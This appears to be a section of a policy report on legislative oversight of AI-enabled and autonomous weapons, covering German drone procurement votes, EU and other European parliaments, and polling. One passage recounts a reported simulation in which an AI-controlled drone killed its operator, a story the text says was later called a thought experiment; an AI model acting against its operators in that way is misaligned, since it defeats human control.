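In July 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance, to send forces on armed missions abroad. Germans therefore call their forces a "parliamentary army". Under a 2005 law, the government's request must state the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of troops, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. Members can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and they can later withdraw their consent. In an emergency the government may send forces first and seek consent afterwards. The Bundestag has never rejected a request, which is unsurprising because the government usually has a majority and can consult its own members first. But ministers must explain the mission before the vote, and the list of capabilities gives members a chance to ask about weapons.

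For purchases, Germany's finance ministry must submit any defence contract above €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee, and the defence ministry cannot sign until the committee approves it. In the Defence Ministry's *Haushaltsausschuss genehmigt Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*, which announced approval of the Arrow air defence system, the minister said he had already submitted 40 such proposals that year, for contracts worth over €26 billion.

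The Bundestag used these powers most forcefully over armed drones. Defence ministers had wanted them since at least 2012, but opponents feared that they would make killing too easy and lead to American-style targeted strikes. In 2018 the budget committee approved the lease of Israeli Heron TP drones that could carry weapons but came without them. The governing parties had agreed that arming the drones would need a separate decision after a thorough legal and ethical debate. The defence ministry held that debate in 2020, but the Social Democrats, the junior coalition partner, withdrew their support that December, saying the public had not had enough time to discuss the issue.

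Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed the politics, and in April 2022 the committees approved about €150 million for 140 missiles for the drones. The conditions ruled out killings that break international law, and the forces could use the drones on armed missions abroad only within a Bundestag mandate. The dispute was about remotely piloted aircraft, but members also used it to reject fully autonomous weapons. The dispute had delayed the armed drones by several years, and whether that delay was justified is part of the wider argument about oversight and speed.

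The committee moved much faster on AI-enabled attack drones. On 25 February 2026 it approved contracts with two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence, for loitering munitions, drones that search for a target and destroy themselves in the attack. DroneXL (2026) put each contract at about €269 million. Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement* (2026) says the drones will go first to a German brigade in Lithuania. Helsing says that its HX-2 can search for and attack targets without a data link, and that a person remains responsible for critical decisions.

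The committee capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new vote on any order above that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The ministry must also report on further spending under the seven-year agreements, according to DroneXL. The whole plan was first projected to cost €4.4 billion, according to Prus's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement*. The initial order therefore covered about an eighth of the plan, and the ministry will have to return to the committee before it has spent half. Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* called this "control-by-instalment". It lets soldiers start using the drones while members wait to see how well they work.

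However, spending caps do not settle how much the AI may decide. During the committee's discussion, the Greens raised concerns about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. IMI (2026), a German group critical of military policy, complained that there was hardly any political debate even though these were the first drones the forces had bought explicitly for attack. It said people were arguing about whether the drones worked, not whether Germany should have them.

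The government planned a further contract of about €300 million with Rheinmetall. The left-wing newspaper *junge Welt* cited a report in *Der Spiegel* that members did not yet know the price or the number of drones. *Der Spiegel* still expected the committee to approve the contract.

### The European Parliament

The European Parliament has no say over what member states buy with their own money. Its members (MEPs) have taken a clear position on AWS in resolutions that do not bind governments. In February 2014 they called for a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, in a resolution on armed drones that passed by 534 to 49. In September 2018 they voted by 566 to 47 for a legally binding international ban on lethal AWS without meaningful human control. In January 2021 they again insisted on human control in a broader resolution on civil and military AI, which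 passed by only 364 to 274. MEPs have since repeated their demand for international rules in resolutions on EU defence policy.

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had more effect as lawmakers. The European Defence Fund, worth about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, pays for joint research and development. MEPs negotiated its rules with member governments, and Article 10 of the 2021 regulation makes lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" ineligible for funding. A company cannot make such a project eligible by promising to act responsibly later.

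The exclusion covers only decisions to select and attack targets in strikes against humans, so it may still allow a weapon designed to destroy radars. The fund can also still pay for defences against AWS. The exclusion does not stop a member state from developing or buying an excluded weapon with national money. The Parliament also helped write the EU's AI Act of 2024, but the act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to member states. A company selling the same software to a hospital and an army would have to follow the act only for the sale to the hospital.

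### France, Belgium and the Netherlands

The French parliament votes on defence budgets and multi-year spending laws, but not on individual weapons contracts. It has more power over military deployments abroad. Under Article 35 of the constitution, the government must inform parliament within three days of the start of an intervention and needs its approval to continue beyond four months.

The French parliament has mainly offered advice on autonomous weapons. In a July 2020 report for the National Assembly's defence committee, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from other military uses of AI. They doubted that a preventive ban would work and wanted France to keep up with its rivals in the technology.

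The French defence ethics committee drew the distinction more precisely in April 2021. It advised France to give up fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by commanders. It accepted partially autonomous lethal weapons, which may identify and attack targets within limits that a commander has set. The Lords committee's two definitions of 2023 closely resemble these categories. France would lose little by giving up the first kind, since few commanders would want a weapon that could change its own rules. The ethics committee advises the armed forces minister, not parliament, so its work gave deputies no new power.

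The French government had already ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2019. At UN talks in 2022, France joined Germany, the Netherlands and four other countries in proposing that states outlaw autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest.

In July 2018 Belgium's Chamber of Representatives passed a resolution asking the government to work for an international ban on killer robots and to make sure that Belgian forces never used them. The resolution was not a law, although parliament had passed laws banning anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, in both cases before there was a treaty. The government pursued the resolution through UN talks, where a single state can block agreement. A Belgian law would have bound Belgium's own forces even without an international agreement.

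In the Netherlands, ministers must inform parliament before they send forces to uphold the international legal order, and they send it updates on large equipment projects. Neither duty gives parliament a formal veto, but both give members time to object. In 2019 the lower house passed a motion asking for binding international rules on new weapons technologies. Two official advisory bodies recommended meaningful human control in 2015 but opposed a moratorium on autonomous weapon systems, and the government broadly agreed. In 2021 the same bodies argued for regulation as well as investment. The government backed international rules and in February 2023 hosted the first summit on responsible military AI. Ministers took up the advice and some of the motion's aims, but kept control of what the forces buy.

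### One attack drone in three countries

The German purchase illustrates these differences. Suppose the German, US and British governments each wanted to spend about €269 million on the same AI-enabled attack drone, which requires a person to approve every strike.

| Stage | Germany | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | The Bundestag votes on the defence budget | Congress can cut the programme or attach conditions | The Commons approves broad totals |
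| **Contract** | The budget committee must approve it before signature | There is no separate vote on the contract, but the Pentagon needs money from Congress | Ministers can sign without notifying Parliament |
| **Further orders** | Another vote if orders exceed a cap | New money each year, which Congress can refuse | The ministry reports yearly on its wider investment plan |
| **Armed mission abroad** | The Bundestag normally votes first | The president must notify Congress within 48 hours | MPs expect a debate first, but ministers interpret the exceptions |

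German members of parliament formally decide on this contract, but the drone may first enter the forces without their approval. Calibre Defence reported that the military had already bought both models for tests in April, when the budget committee had not yet voted on the main order. Contracts under €25 million do not need a vote. The brigade's presence in Lithuania also needs no parliamentary mandate, because stationing troops in an allied country in peacetime does not count as an armed mission.

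Congress would usually learn of the drone earlier, from the documents supporting the Pentagon's budget request, and it could refuse the money. But it might learn little about the AI. Because a person approves each target, the drone would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. The Pentagon would also have no reason to include it in its annual report on lethal AWS. Congress can also approve the money late. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting committee approval in mid-November, six weeks into the financial year it was meant to fund.

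British MPs might first hear of the drone from the investment plan, a press release or an answer to a written question, perhaps after ministers had signed the contract. The Defence Committee could then hold an inquiry but could not cancel the order.

A later software update could let the drone attack without asking for approval. If the update did not need a large new contract, even the German budget committee might not get a vote. The Pentagon's directive requires new tests after changes to a system, and the British ministry accepts that a material change would require another legal review, but in both countries officials decide whether the weapon has passed.

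## Would stronger oversight do more good than harm?

### The cost in time

Giving Parliament a say over a contract or a software update would take time, and many defence specialists think Britain has little to spare. In the Lords debate of April 2024, Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former defence minister, said Britain would be "left at a serious disadvantage" if its enemies embraced AI enthusiastically and it did not. Lord Houghton, the former head of the armed forces, urged the minister not to let "undue caution" inhibit progress. He thought a poorly funded military had to be technically ambitious. Houghton had declared advisory roles with three companies interested in defence AI, including Thales, so he knew the industry's concerns and had a stake in them. Parallel Parliament records the Earl of Erroll saying more bluntly of his own institution, "We are no good at scrutinising at high speed".

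Earl Attlee described the hardest case, which comes from Ukraine. If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, a country fighting for survival must let the drone choose its own targets or risk heavy losses. If parliament took weeks to approve the change, people could die. But oversight laws can include exceptions for emergencies, as German and American rules do. A British law could too, though ministers might stretch the exception, as they have with the convention on military action.

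In peacetime, Parliament does not approve weapons contracts, so parliamentary approval cannot explain why British weapons arrive late. Hamilton said in the same speech that the ministry's ability to buy equipment had been "lacking for years", including when he was responsible for some of it. Lord Mitchell doubted that officials used to buying hardware from BAE Systems or Lockheed Martin could deal with Silicon Valley software companies. In 2026 ministers published their investment plan months late, and MPs complained about the lost time.

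An extra check could still do harm, despite those failings. Germany offers better evidence, though it is mixed. The Bundestag took four years to settle whether Germany's leased drones should carry weapons, but in 2026 its budget committee approved AI-enabled attack drones with little political argument. The procedure was much less of an obstacle once the main parties agreed that Germany needed such weapons. A veto is likely to cause long delays when members disagree about whether to have a weapon at all, which is also when the case for a vote is strongest.

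Legislators can also use their powers to push a ministry to adopt AI faster. The Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act, one of the US bills behind the Senate's 2026 text, would direct the Pentagon to use AI and autonomy as fully as practicable. According to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), the bill would also require more human oversight for riskier systems.

Lord Stevens wanted officials to be free to try new ways of buying technology "without post-hoc 'Gotcha' censure from us". An official who expects a hostile hearing may well choose an established supplier and a familiar product. Stevens suggested that Parliament should accept more risk "within carefully set parameters". Members would need to know about a programme before it went wrong to help set those parameters, so his argument supports informing them early.

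Some governments have been able to act faster by moving military money outside the ordinary defence budget. *As military spending mounts, parliamentary oversight must keep pace* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites Germany's €100 billion special fund and a Polish fund that provided a third of the country's military spending in 2023. The essay accepts that such funds let governments react quickly, but warns that they can weaken transparency and democratic oversight. It also cites a UN advisory board's argument that better legislative oversight could reduce waste and the risk of corruption.

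### Classified weapons

The Earl of Minto, then a defence minister, promised peers as much transparency as possible "within the obvious national security constraints". If MPs revealed, for example, that a drone's software could not recognise tanks under a certain type of netting, an enemy would use that netting to hide its tanks. But MPs cannot judge the drone without knowing about such weaknesses.

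Parliament already has one way of handling such secrets. The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, oversees the intelligence agencies and sees classified material. The prime minister nominates its members and can remove sensitive passages from its reports. In 2017 it reported on the intelligence behind an RAF drone strike in Syria that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State. It concluded that Khan had posed a serious threat, but complained that ministers had withheld documents it considered important. A closed committee can therefore examine even a lethal strike, though it depends on ministers for evidence.

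In June 2026 the Government agreed to seek a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons spending. The Defence Nuclear Enterprise (2026), which runs the UK's nuclear deterrent programmes, announced plans for a committee of MPs to examine its expenditure and programmes, as the Public Accounts Committee had recommended in 2024. The committee would also consider National Audit Office reports on nuclear programmes. The prime minister would appoint its members, and it would work under "the necessary controls". The Commons must approve the arrangement. In September, Allison (2026) reported in *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending* that the Government was still working with Parliament to set it up.

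Allison reported that the nuclear enterprise spent £12 billion in 2025/26. It has a ring-fenced budget and more freedom than before to approve its own spending, which the Government says allows faster decisions. Ministers have accepted more scrutiny of a programme they also want to speed up. If a few MPs can examine nuclear programmes in private, it is hard to argue that the AI in a drone is too secret for any MP to examine.

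The nuclear committee would still be an imperfect model for AWS. It covers money and programmes, while a committee on AWS would also need to ask how a weapon chooses targets and how often it is wrong. A prime minister who appoints the members can leave out awkward candidates. Members who learn something alarming in a closed session cannot tell voters, so they must try to persuade ministers in private.

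Secrecy can also stop people learning from accidents. During the Lords inquiry, newspapers reported that an AI-controlled American drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The committee asked the United States, which said this had never happened. The officer who told the story had by then said he was describing a thought experiment. "That might be true—who knows?" Hamilton told peers. He contrasted this with airlines, which make flying safer for everyone by sharing information about accidents. Hamilton was among the peers least keen on regulating AWS, but his comparison supports the kind of incident reporting that both US armed services committees proposed in 2026.

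### Who understands the software?

Lord Houghton's account of the inquiry gives some support to the view that legislators know too little. He said that the technical witnesses were "extremely diverse" in their views on risk and timescale, and that members found it difficult to shake off the feeling that they were missing "some killer fact". They felt this even though the committee had two specialist advisers and most of a year to study one subject. Its work also dated quickly. Lord Mitchell pointed out that Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, had only a footnote in the report, although by the time of the debate it was the third most valuable company on the US stock market. He said the committee had also missed Anduril, an American maker of AI-enabled attack drones.

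MPs voting on a contract after a short debate would probably know less. But members do not need to understand the code to ask who tested a weapon, how its error rate compares with a human crew's, and what will happen when the software changes. Auditors and independent engineers can help them check the answers. The ministry also struggles to hire AI specialists, so it cannot assume that its officials know enough. Houghton himself concluded that the subject needs "persistent and dynamic stewardship". A permanent committee with technical staff could provide this, unlike the temporary Lords committee.

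Stevens thought Parliament would be making a "category mistake" if it regulated AI as a separate type of weapon, because AI is a range of general-purpose technologies that will spread through most equipment. A duty to report every AI-enabled weapon might eventually cover almost everything the forces buy, including software that only predicts when an engine needs repair. Parliament could avoid this by limiting the duty to weapons that can select and attack targets, but it would then need the definition of AWS that the ministry refuses to adopt.

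### Military law and the ministry's own checks

Some people think existing controls are enough. Houghton told peers that the use of lethal force is "already remarkably well regulated", at least by the forces of "more civilised societies". He said the committee had come to understand that people will nearly always make the decision when a legal or ethical constraint applies. Minto saw the main safeguard as human involvement throughout a weapon's life, supervised by trained and experienced people. On this view, commanders and military lawyers already provide oversight, and Parliament would only duplicate it with less knowledge.

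Their argument depends on the ministry being a good judge of its own weapons. The ministry that wants a weapon also decides whether its software can tell civilians from combatants well enough to comply with IHL. Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* pointed out that the ministry told the Lords it would have to adapt these checks, known as Article 36 reviews, and that a change of operating environment might require new tests. Software that identifies vehicles reliably in a Baltic forest may do worse in a desert town. If officials decide that the difference does not matter, Parliament may never hear of it.

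A rule that a person must approve each attack also doesn't guarantee careful review. Baroness Hodgson, a Conservative member of the committee, cited reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel has used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to those reports, officers spent about 20 seconds considering each target. If a ministry told Parliament only that a person approved every strike, members would not learn how long that person had or what information they saw. Hodgson also mentioned the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of branch managers on evidence from faulty accounting software. The Post Office had insisted for years that the software was reliable.

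Some former officers want legislators involved for similar reasons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, said that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". Another expert in the article explained that ordinary planning involves many specialists, whose different knowledge provides checks and balances. Software may account for the same factors, but how it reaches a decision is almost impossible to understand. If AI replaces some of those planners, it also removes some of the internal checks that Houghton thought sufficient. British reviewers may be careful and independent-minded, but Parliament cannot tell while the ministry keeps their reviews of individual weapons private.

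### Campaigners and the treaty

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, wants an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. Bailey's October 2026 petition also asks the Government to support a treaty and ensure meaningful human control, but it does not ask for new powers for Parliament.

Drone Wars UK has focused more on the ministry's accountability at home. The ministry says it consults a very wide range of people, including civil society groups. Drone Wars argued that in practice the ministry listens to experts who largely agree with it and politely ignores its critics. The group called the ministry's reply to the Lords "a public relations document". Drone Wars has long opposed armed drones, so its disappointment is unsurprising, but the ministry itself had admitted that it rarely consults the public.

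The Lords inquiry gave these critics a better hearing. Hamilton complained that he did not understand why so many witnesses from Stop Killer Robots had appeared, and Houghton called some expert witnesses "technical doom-mongers". The committee listened to these witnesses and still recommended that Britain proceed, so parliamentary scrutiny need not give campaigners control over policy.

A person can support stronger oversight without supporting a ban. Lord Erroll noted that Britain had joined the treaty against cluster munitions while several serious military powers, including an ally, had not. He feared that countries with little respect for the law would use it to "shackle" those that obey it. That is an argument against a treaty on AWS, but it has little force against a duty to tell MPs about a planned purchase, because such a duty would not prohibit any weapon. The US Senate committee's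 text that Liang described also regulates AWS without banning them.

Someone could also want a ban without wanting more power for Parliament. Ministers could sign a treaty banning some weapons and still buy the permitted ones without consulting MPs. Some campaigners might prefer Parliament not to vote on individual weapons, because a vote in favour would give an autonomous weapon system democratic approval.

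### Public opinion

Campaigners often cite polls as evidence of public support. In December 2018 an Ipsos survey commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that 61% of people across 26 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems and 22% supported it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019). Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows* put opposition in the UK at 54%. It compared the overall 61% with 56% in a near-identical survey in January 2017, but that survey covered only 23 countries, so some of the rise may reflect the change in countries. Among opponents, 66% thought machines should not be allowed to kill and 54% worried that the weapons would be "unaccountable".

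*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a more detailed survey, conducted by Ipsos in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries. People rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". In every country, people gave the lowest ratings to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Its average rating in Britain was 3.89, just below the scale's midpoint of 4 (the paper gives the midpoint as 3.5). People were more comfortable with AI that analyses satellite images or suggests options to a commander. Those who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support military AI in general. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system.

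Answers in other recent polls varied with the question asked. In the United States, Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked about a treaty ban, and Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reported Gallup's results on developing weapons. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by an advocacy group, asked about human approval, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about choosing targets. For Britain, UK Defence Journal's *Polling shows Britons feel less safe than five years ago* reported figures on investment.

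| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program for Public Consultation**, July–August 2025 | 1,202 US adults | A treaty banning the development of lethal AWS, with an agency to enforce it | 74% in favour |
| **Vigers and Lall**, September 2025 | US adults | The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| **UK Defence Journal**, November 2025 | People in the UK | Investing in AI and autonomous technologies for defence | About two-thirds support |
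| **ARI**, March 2026 | 2,200 US adults | Requiring a person to approve lethal force by an AI-powered system | 72% support, 13% oppose |
| **Quinnipiac University**, March 2026 | 1,397 US adults | The military using AI to select targets | 36% support, 51% oppose |

The British result is compatible with unease about autonomous weapon systems (AWS), because "AI and autonomous technologies" could include mine-clearing robots and software for sorting intelligence. Quinnipiac did not specify whether a person would approve the targets, so its result does not show what people think of AWS specifically.

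Public support also depends on what rivals do. In the Gallup poll, support for developing such weapons rose to 53% if other countries developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that US defence officials describe competition with China in similar terms. The Program for Public Consultation gave people arguments for and against a treaty before asking whether they supported it. Majorities found the arguments against it convincing, including the risk of giving enemies an advantage, but 74% still supported it, down from 81% in March 2024.

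Survey experiments, which give different groups different scenarios, confirm that support for autonomous weapons depends on how they are used and how well they work. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which 61% supported autonomous weapons that protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, but only 41% supported offensive ones that were no more effective. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* pointed out that many American experiments used terrorists as the targets, so their results may overstate support.

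Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's views depends on whether those views rest on moral conviction or on concern about outcomes. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill is unlikely to care about a better test result, but someone worried about mistakes might. The ministry holds the test results for British weapons, so people worried about mistakes cannot form a well-informed opinion unless it releases some of the results or lets Parliament examine them.

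Little polling has measured support for parliamentary control. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, several American pollsters asked who should decide how the military uses a company's AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026), 44% said companies should be able to restrict its use and 25% said the military should be able to use it as it wants. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 42% of 1,541 registered voters favoured the company, 17% favoured the military and 23% wanted a compromise. Neither report lists Congress among the choices, but Change Research said that people who picked "something else" and explained their answer often called for congressional oversight.

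Even less is known about Britain. Blagden, Krebs and Ralston write in *Dangerous Deference* that researchers know little about how Britons think elected politicians and military officers should share decisions on the use of force. A person who dislikes autonomous weapons might want MPs to vote on them, or might trust generals more than MPs. To find out, a pollster would have to ask whether ministers should need a committee's approval before buying a weapon that can choose its own targets, or should only have to inform the committee.
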